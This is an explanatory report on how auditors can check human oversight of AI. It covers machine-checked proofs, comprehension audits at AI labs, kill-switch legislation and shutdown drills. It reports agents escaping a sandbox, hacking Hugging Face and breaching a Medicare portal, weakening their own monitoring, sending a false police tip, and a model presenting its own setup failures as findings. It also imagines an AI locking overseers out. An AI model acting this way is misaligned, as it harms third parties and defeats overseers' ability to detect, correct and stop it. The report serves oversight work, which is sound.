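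A clean list isn't quite enough, because a theorem can also contain conditions. In lecture slides for VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, Bartosz Naskręcki warns that a theorem may be sound but empty if nothing meets its conditions. A proof that the insurer's software is safe "whenever every customer's form is complete" would be of little use if no form were ever complete.

The remaining risk was a flaw in the checker. Lean's kernel has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and it may have others. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several independent checkers, so that a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious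 code in the original files couldn't interfere with them.

### Verified before anyone understood it

By 22 November the proof had been certified, and Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to it, written with help from three companies' AI tools. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years.

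Mathematicians could accept the theorem without that work. An overseer who relies on a proof has more reason to understand it, or at least what it covers. If the insurer replaces its limit per claim with a limit per year, the old proof remains valid and the kernel will still accept it. But someone has to notice that the proof doesn't rule out payments above the yearly limit.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now treats understanding as a requirement separate from correctness. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by people unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. The number of submissions did rise, with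 1,665 papers on the public list, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

Authors may use AI if they disclose it, but they must put their names to their papers, agree to have them posted publicly and appear on no more than five. They must also send a 20-to-30-minute video in which a human author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.

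Reviewing the videos takes fairly little time. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. But they are weaker evidence of understanding than a conversation would be, because AI may help to organise the presentation, nobody interrupts with a question, and reviewers don't have to watch. An AI company that tested its staff's understanding could at least ask follow-up questions.

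### Work that people had to grade by hand

Most work has no formal statement that a kernel could check. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how the research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

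In November, Epoch published results for newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high score on that index therefore could not replace having people grade the work.

In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could confirm the 22% figure, but somebody had to know what the experiment was for to recognise that its setup was at fault and the finding was worthless.

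Eleven tasks from one employer are a small sample, and some of the grading, such as whether a chart looks cluttered, depends on taste. The limit of what models can do also shifts. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. More importantly, hand grading worked because Epoch's staff could still recognise better work than the models produced. If the models overtake them at research, nobody will have the equivalent of a proof checker's kernel to verify the work instead.

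### Duties that could rest on a proof

Software properties are the best candidates for machine-checked evidence. An auditor can test Article 14's power to override by logging in as a loan officer and rejecting a credit score, but the result covers only that one rejection. A proof could show that the software never uses a score after an officer has rejected it, for any applicant and any sequence of clicks, but it could not show that officers reject the right scores.

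Such proofs already exist for working software. Slides from Lean (2026) describe SampCert, which has more than 12,000 lines of proof about code for differential privacy. This method adds random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal facts about individuals. Its mathematics had long been sound, but an attack broke some implementations by exploiting the way computers round numbers. The proof therefore has to cover the code that runs, or something very close to it.

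Access rules are also suitable for computer-checked proof, for example a rule that only two named managers may switch off the logs. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for writing such rules. According to the Lean website, the developers prove security properties of a model of the system, then run the model and the production code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof covers the model, but only tests check that the production code matches it, so an auditor should ask how many inputs the developers tried and how they chose them. A proof about permissions also wouldn't stop a manager from lending someone else a password.

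Arithmetic is even easier for a machine to check. It can confirm that every payout equals the assessed damage minus the excess, up to the limit. But the proof has to assume whether the damage came from a flood or from years of neglect, because that depends on what happened in the kitchen.

The same difficulty affects all of diagnosis. To prove that an AI system finds every cancer, someone would first have to define cancer in terms of the pixels of a mammogram, and a hospital with such a definition could use it in place of the AI. A proof can still guarantee that a system stays within set limits. It could show that an insulin pump never exceeds the maximum dose a doctor has set, but not that this maximum is right for the patient.

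In policy, people have to choose the goal before there is anything to prove. A bank could prove that its lending rule satisfies one definition of fairness, but the proof would give no reason to prefer that definition to the others the rule violates. Research judgement is even less suited to proof, as the experiment with the missing answers suggests, because much of the skill is deciding which claim is worth testing.

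Most systems mix these kinds of work, so a company could truthfully advertise a "formally verified" claims system when the proof covered only the payment limit. An audit opinion that relies on a proof should therefore state in plain words what was proved, list the assumptions, and name the people who checked that this wording matches the formal statement.

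## Comprehension audits at AI laboratories

STOC's committee wants evidence that mathematicians understand the papers they write with AI. AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because AI agents now write most of the code behind their next models, and no proof checker can certify that work as a whole. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. If nobody could explain it, work that depends on it would stop until somebody could. When they published the proposal in October, they knew of no AI company that made development depend on such a test and had no results from real use.

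### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. Pistillo and colleagues report that it had passed 90% by November 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite public statements by Greg Brockman and Sundar Pichai that AI writes 80% of new code at OpenAI and 75% at Google.

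These percentages are weak evidence of how well engineers understand the code, since an engineer can approve AI-written code with or without reading it. But the volume of code makes reading it harder. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to deal with all the extra code.

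OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures working time. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and by November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention in more than half of cases. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person who intervenes may understand the code or may only have noticed that the output was wrong.

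In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic tries to show outsiders how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

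"Leads" is the second-highest of six levels on a scale from Epoch AI. It means the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

The 26% also depends on Claude's own judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude examined how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. An auditor would want people to rate some of the same tasks for comparison.

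Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, said that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read the first one's output. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Three people can't represent thousands, and worried employees may be more likely to speak up. Still, Pistillo and colleagues found a similar admission in a company's official reporting, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

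### How an audit would work

The auditors would examine one "contribution" at a time, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the way the company trains its models. It might consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much of it AI did. The process has six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** Auditors with the qualifications of subject experts learn the company's systems, much as a new engineer would.
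2. **Monitoring.** They follow experiments, code changes and planned releases, and look for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. **Selection.** They choose contributions at random, for their importance or because of warning signs, within a fixed budget of audits.
4. **The audit.** They study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.
5. **Response.** The team may ask for corrections to the draft report or appeal, and the company must remedy any failure.
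6. **Strategic updates.** The auditors report trends, compare their grading with one another's and revise the standards.

The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI to find a file and put it on the screen, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. They don't each have to know everything, as long as someone on the team can explain each important part. They must also say if they learned an answer only after finishing the work, because the audit is meant to establish what they understood when they approved it.

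How much the team must understand depends on the subject. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, of how the software behaves and of how it made its decisions. Good familiarity is enough for the findings and the analysis of results. Bodkin and colleagues set only a limited standard for the inner workings of an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour, and they don't require anyone to explain more than the field as a whole can.

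They illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable generated and they edited. In one, agents have written about 70% of a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves out any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see the code that does this. A colleague finds it, but it keeps unfinished runs and fills in any missing score with the median. An unfinished run could therefore outrank a finished one, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

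The team fails, even though people had reviewed every code change and the usual measures looked good. A recorded talk of the kind STOC requires would probably not have revealed the problem, because it emerged only in response to a follow-up question.

A team can also get a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing a gap in a less important area. After a failure, the company must pause work on the contribution and hold back anything that depends on it, even from internal use, until the auditors have verified the remedy. After repeated failures, the department loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until it meets them.

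Appeals go to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study. The pause stays in force during the appeal. No individual should face discipline or a worse performance review because of a failure.

If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that auditors never pass a team that should fail. If they recognised only 60% of the failures they examined, 17 audits would give a 94% chance of finding one, and they would need 29 for a 99% chance.

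The sample is mainly meant to show whether a closer look is justified, and one failure is enough to justify one. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how common failures are. If one of 17 audits fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 29%. Even 17 passes in a row would show only that the rate is probably below 16%.

### Evidence that understanding is declining

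The best experimental evidence that Bodkin and colleagues cite comes from Shen and Tamkin, who in 2026 ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it didn't make them significantly faster on average.

These experiments are good evidence about people who are learning something new. They apply less directly to researchers at AI companies, many of whom could program well before they had agents, and who seem to work faster with them. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. But an engineer whose agents write thousands of lines a day constantly encounters unfamiliar code, so the experiments are probably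 somewhat relevant to laboratories too.

Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest there is a "cognitive integrity threshold", a minimum level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. They would test people periodically without AI and require institutions to act when the results are too low. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin's paper doesn't specify how to apply the threshold at a leading AI company. Comprehension audits are an attempt to specify this. Understanding may well decline gradually, with no point at which oversight suddenly becomes useless, so the pass mark would be partly a matter of choice.

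Bodkin and colleagues also collected their own data from 2,135 open-source code repositories of AI developers. They counted human reviewers' comments on particular lines of proposed changes, and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The first two rows of this table give their figures, and the other two are calculated from their totals. All four rows leave out accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes.

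| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, partly because changes became much longer. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, with almost no difference between changes with and without detected AI. Reviewers should probably have more to say about 600 lines than about 370, so the decline may mean that they are paying less attention. But the extra lines may have been trivial, since the count includes automatically generated files. Reviewers may also have less to correct if the code is better or an AI reviewer has already commented on it.

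The comparison between the last two columns is unreliable because many AI tools leave no trace, so the "no AI" group certainly contains some AI-written code. The difference in human review rates also disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight repositories by their number of regular contributors. Human review was least common for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed only 20% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, or 44% in repositories that were active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume, so nobody knows how much of the accounts' code came from AI.

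None of this measures understanding inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures to decide which contributions to audit, and warn that stable figures don't prove people understand the work.

They also expect the audits to improve understanding, because staff will know that someone may question them. They cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That is encouraging, given how little evidence there is for accountability as a remedy in medicine. But protecting staff from any personal consequences, which should make them more honest, may also make them feel less accountable.

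### Reactor operators and pilots

Other industries already examine people before letting them operate dangerous machines. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test. A pilot must pass a knowledge test and a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions and watches the candidate fly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, doesn't require overseers to take an examination.

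Bodkin and colleagues concede that these licences cover machines whose theory is well understood. A flying examiner knows what a stalled wing does and how the pilot should respond. An auditor at an AI company would have to devise new questions for every contribution, and some questions, such as why a model suddenly became better at mathematics, may have no agreed answer.

Aircraft also change slowly, whereas an AI company may replace much of its code within months, so a licence for its engineers would soon be out of date. Auditing contributions one by one avoids that problem, but unlike the audits, the licensing tests cover what candidates do as well as what they can explain. A pilot who can describe the procedure for an engine failure will still fail the practical test if she can't carry it out.

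### Passing an audit and still missing errors

The second fictional case shows that explaining a problem can be very different from judging it well. One benchmark gives a strange result, so an engineer runs the tests again and reports only the second run. The engineer can list three possible causes but doesn't know which is right, and can't justify discarding the first run. The engineer also didn't record the problem in the company's bug tracker. The team still passes because the engineer understands what happened and what remains unknown, but the auditors recommend more rigorous analysis.

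Bodkin and colleagues separate the two deliberately, so that a failed audit always means a loss of understanding. This makes the grade clearer but narrower, since a company could pass every audit and still release a model based on a badly analysed safety test. They describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and don't claim that the audits keep AI under control. To test whether the team could also catch errors, an auditor would have to plant some.

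The exemption for model internals is hard to avoid, because a test that nobody could pass would stop all AI research. But it leaves out what may matter most. A team could explain every line of its training code without knowing whether the resulting model deceives people, or why. An audit opinion should therefore state only that the team understands how it built the model.

Some people doubt that humans need to understand the code if AI can check it better. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody proves it adequate. Anthropic's result is a good argument for using both AI review and human understanding. It doesn't show that Claude would notice a flaw that another copy of Claude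 had planted, and people would have to understand the review system to judge whether it could.

### Cramming and pausing

A team that knows an audit is coming can study for it. Bodkin and colleagues would make this difficult by preparing in secret, giving little notice and asking follow-up questions. They would also look in old documents for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. They don't say how many days' notice is short enough, and the limit is probably getting shorter, since an AI tutor can explain a large program quickly. A team that studies hard before the audit does end up understanding its work, but the audited teams are then no longer a representative sample, because they understand their work better than unaudited teams do.

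Competition is a more serious obstacle, because a company that stops work after a failed audit may fall behind one that holds no audits. Bodkin and colleagues answer that the best solution is a legal requirement for every company, and that companies also compete to look safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand.

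A pause might disrupt a company's work less than companies fear. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments. The computing power used to train those models in one particular way fell by a further 59% in the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company that paused one contribution could probably redirect its computers in the same way. That makes a pause easier to accept, but a failed audit might therefore hardly slow the company down.

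### Who could examine the experts

The auditors must understand the work about as well as the people they question. Bodkin and colleagues would hire qualified experts and keep them at the company for months. The experts could use AI to prepare, but they would have to conduct the meeting and justify the grade from their own understanding. This could work while human experts can still follow the research. After that, an auditor could still fail a team that admits it doesn't understand the work, but might be unable to tell a correct explanation from a plausible one.

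Such experts are also scarce, and there are few companies for them to audit. An auditor who depends on one of those companies for income or access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

Giving auditors access doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the research organisation examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power goes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment. If comprehension audits ran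 on the same terms, the public might learn that a team had passed but not what the auditors had asked. Under the proposal, the review board could at least see the full record.

### A pilot study

Bodkin and colleagues want to try the method at a leading AI company, without binding pauses. Two auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over about three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if one in ten contributions would fail. They estimate that this would take about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from staff, not counting onboarding. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

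They would judge the pilot's success by several measures, including whether the two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90% of the time. But auditors could reach that level by chance. If each failed a random 5% of topics and passed the rest, they would agree about 90% of the time. The pilot should therefore also report how often the auditors agree about the failures.

Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work very well or the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. A control group would help. The company could give engineers who had no part in a contribution two days to study it with AI, then send them to some of the meetings in place of the real team. The auditors would have to grade them without seeing the list of who had worked on what. If the stand-ins passed as often as the real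 contributors, a pass would be poor evidence that anyone had understood the work when they approved it.

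## Shutdown rules and the agent incidents of 2026

The skill gap between an AI system and its overseers matters least when they need to stop it, and it needn't prevent them from noticing trouble. People don't have to be better at research than an AI agent to see that it has broken into a system without permission. Yet in 2026 companies sometimes noticed months late.

A kill switch lets an organisation quickly shut down processes it believes are contributing to harm. Refineries and chemical plants have long had them (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*), and lawmakers now want them for AI.

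### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed-off research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

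The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that run a powerful AI system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A system counts as powerful if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, and would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to:

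- stop the model from producing any output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut it down

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving services to an earlier version.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities. An order requires a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally killing ten people or causing $100 million of damage. Covered incidents also include loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

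The company would have to preserve the model and the automatic records of its activity, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. It could be fined up to $20 million a day for violations. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and if the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused.

An auditor could check all four abilities, but the bill sets no time limit for a halt beyond "as soon as practicable" and doesn't require anyone to practise halting. Homeland Security would verify a shutdown only after ordering it. A technical defect wouldn't count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. This gives an honest company a good reason to look for defects, but a company that never tests its switch may not discover a defect, so the 30-day period may never start.

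The bill is not law. The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced in July. In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it "this year", according to a news report republished by his office (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described such requirements as proposals.

California doesn't require a kill switch either. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included one (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). He revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026, but only asked experts to consider a shutoff, alongside independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). He also told a state agency to speed up AI oversight laws that California had already enacted (MyNewsLA, *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’*,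 2026).

### Who decides, and what gets switched off

The sponsors argue that nothing now requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. One supporter compares kill switches to brakes, which let cars go faster. The poll shows that the idea is popular but provides little evidence about whether a switch would work.

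A better argument for the bill is that the US government has already forced a shutdown without it. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. The bill would at least provide a standard, an appeal and a report to Congress.

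In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would carry out a shutdown, what would be shut down, and when that would be justified. The bill only partly answers these questions.

It names the official who can give a government order, but not the employee authorised to stop a model before any official has heard of the problem. It also requires companies to have the abilities without saying when they must use them on their own initiative. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the organisation in technical control of a system's off switch isn't always the AI's developer or owner. It could be a cloud company that runs the chips, for instance.

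It is also uncertain how much a shutdown order would switch off. The June order targeted foreign nationals, but the only switch available affected everybody. Feldgoise and colleagues compare disconnecting one chip with disconnecting a data centre, and suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. Under the bill, orders should be proportionate. That should help, but a company can follow a narrow order only if it has built a way to shut off the order's target without affecting everything else. No developer can switch off copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

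The justification for an order is too broad, because "loss of control", read literally, could include a customer-service agent that starts chasing good reviews instead of solving problems. It may also be too narrow, because a covered incident must happen outside "structured testing", and the Hugging Face hack, one of the sponsors' main examples, began in a research environment. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but it would be better if the text said whether such an incident is covered.

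### A drill that an auditor could witness

Pressing the stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires may be enough to test one system, but a company with thousands of agents needs an unannounced drill. A senior manager would agree the limits with the auditor, but the staff who have to respond wouldn't know the date. The auditor would then order the shutdown the way a real order would come, such as by calling the engineer on duty on a Sunday night. Few people should know in advance, since American airports had trouble keeping their covert tests secret from screeners.

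The company might make these claims, with its own figure for the time limit:

| Claim | Evidence for the auditor to collect |
|---|---|
| The last copy stops within ten minutes | Times of the order, of the decision to obey it and of the last action by any copy |
| Every running copy stops | The company's list of copies, compared with billing and network records |
| Interrupted work is left in a safe state | A sample of unfinished tasks, such as half-sent payments |
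| Essential services carry on | Whether customers reach a backup, and how well it works |
| The logs survive | An attempt to reconstruct the last hour of some agents' work |

Auditors should measure the time to halt up to when the last copy stops, because an average would hide a few slow ones. In ten minutes, 30,000 agents that each act every five seconds take 3.6 million actions. Timing the human part separately also helps, because a command that works in two seconds is little use if the engineer spends an hour looking for someone with the authority to approve it.

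A halt that stops 99.9% of those 30,000 agents leaves 30 running. An auditor who checked 3,000 of the 30,000 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30. This check works only if the company's list of agents is complete. An agent may have started copies that nobody recorded, so the auditor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the list, such as computing bills and network traffic.

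The auditor needs to check the backup separately, because an earlier version of the model may have the same fault, and staff who haven't handled claims by hand for two years may be slow at it. A complete halt could be too dangerous to rehearse in a hospital. The auditor could instead stop one department's system at a quiet time, though success there wouldn't show that the command works everywhere at once.

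Shutdown switches with a narrower scope are easier to test often. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the shutdown order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". An auditor could partly test that claim by including in a shutdown test a harmless program whose task is to keep running.

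One successful drill is weak evidence of reliability. As with planted errors, showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. With monthly drills, that would take nearly five years, during which the company would replace much of the system. Frequent tests of single agents, with an occasional full drill, are a reasonable compromise.

### How long the Medicare breach went unnoticed

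In June, an experimental OpenAI model breached an Australian Medicare portal. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was training and evaluating the model for internal use and had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained non-public access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

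Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent broke in at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

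| Interval | Length | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Action to detection | At most 54 days | Yes |
| Action to halt | Unknown | No |
| Detection to notification | At least 29 days | Yes |
| Notification to first reading | Almost 36 hours | Yes |
| Notification to confirmation | 5 days | Yes |
| Notification to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Yes |

(The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June, as it still was in America, which makes the delay before notification 84 days instead of 83.)

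Neither OpenAI's statement, as Gibson quotes it, nor the parliamentary timeline gives the time the run ended, so an interval that matters for an audit of shutdown is missing. The agent may have finished its task, in which case nobody used a switch and the switch's speed made no difference.

OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face incident in July prompted it to review old records. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so 54 days may have been fast once it started. If OpenAI had deleted its June logs at the end of July, it might never have found the breach.

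Records can also show where a company's accounts differ. In its September email, OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). The later statement that Gibson quotes lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, and an auditor would want to know when it did and whether it corrected the email.

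Part of the delay was on the Australian side. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived. An auditor can easily test this line of contact by asking the company whom it would call in each country and checking that somebody answers.

In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia. The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That figure doesn't show how long detection and reporting each took, or when the run ended. If Anthropic took eight weeks to notice the tip, it needs better monitoring, but if it noticed within a day and didn't report it, it needs a reporting deadline.

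There were other delays. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but didn't discover or disclose until months later. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). An average of the known delays would probably be too low, because the incidents that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing.

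### Whether a reporting deadline would have helped

The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If that rule had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's deadline would have been 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email. But the rule might not have applied, since the breach happened during training and evaluation. The report would have gone to the US Department of Homeland Security, and the bill doesn't require a company to notify an organisation its AI has broken into.

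The public might not have seen the report either. Under the bill, freedom-of-information laws don't cover non-public information that companies submit. It makes sense to keep some of this information secret, such as the details of an unfixed vulnerability. Dates are much less sensitive, and an auditor or regulator could publish the intervals without the technical details.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Australia plans an AI safety regulator and a legal duty to report hacks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. Both measures should shorten the time between detection and notification, but neither directly shortens the time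 between an incident and its detection.

### Knowing when to use the switch

A shutdown drill begins with an order to stop the system, so it doesn't test whether an overseer would notice a real problem and decide to give that order. Even if OpenAI had had a switch that halted every agent in one minute, the Medicare breach would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days.

An auditor can measure part of what the drill leaves out by starting the timer earlier, when an agent first attempts something forbidden. A test agent could try to open a page that the auditor has set up and marked off-limits, and the auditor would record how long somebody takes to notice the attempt, decide what to do and stop the agent. Some agents weakened their own monitoring in 2026, so the alerts being tested shouldn't depend on software that the agents can change.

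Deciding whether to stop the agents is hard even when the evidence arrives promptly. Suppose that stopping them for a day costs £200,000 and a serious breach would cost £10 million. If a halt would prevent the breach, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 2% (£200,000 / £10 million). But an engineer who stopped the agents each time the chance was exactly 2% would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Most people would wait for stronger evidence, particularly if their manager had complained about the last false alarm. In a drill, the engineer is ordered to stop the agents and so doesn't have to risk being wrong.

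A better test of judgement would give the engineer on duty a series of records, some from real incidents and some from harmless runs, and ask after each page whether to stop the agent. The auditor could then calculate a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and measure how early the engineer acted. The Medicare case would suit this test because, before the agent broke into the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An engineer could have recognised that warning sign without the agent's research skills.

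Other warning signs take skill to spot. A piece of safety research with a subtle flaw may look like good work to everyone who reads it, so nobody would think of stopping the agent that wrote it. A break-in is easier to catch because it leaves traces that a simple rule can detect, such as a request to a forbidden address.

A drill also usually tests a system that doesn't resist being stopped. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The harmless test program would reveal some such weaknesses, but it can resist only in ways its author thought of. The auditor should therefore look for a way to cut power or network access that doesn't depend on any system the AI can reach, and include it in the drill.

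## A worked audit of one system

An imaginary hospital uses an AI system to look for lung cancer on chest scans. The system labels each scan "suspicious" or "clear", and a radiologist then approves or changes the label. All figures about the hospital and its staff are also invented. The system is right on 97% of scans, while the radiologists, working alone, are right on 92%. The law requires effective human control, and an auditor has to find out whether the hospital complies.

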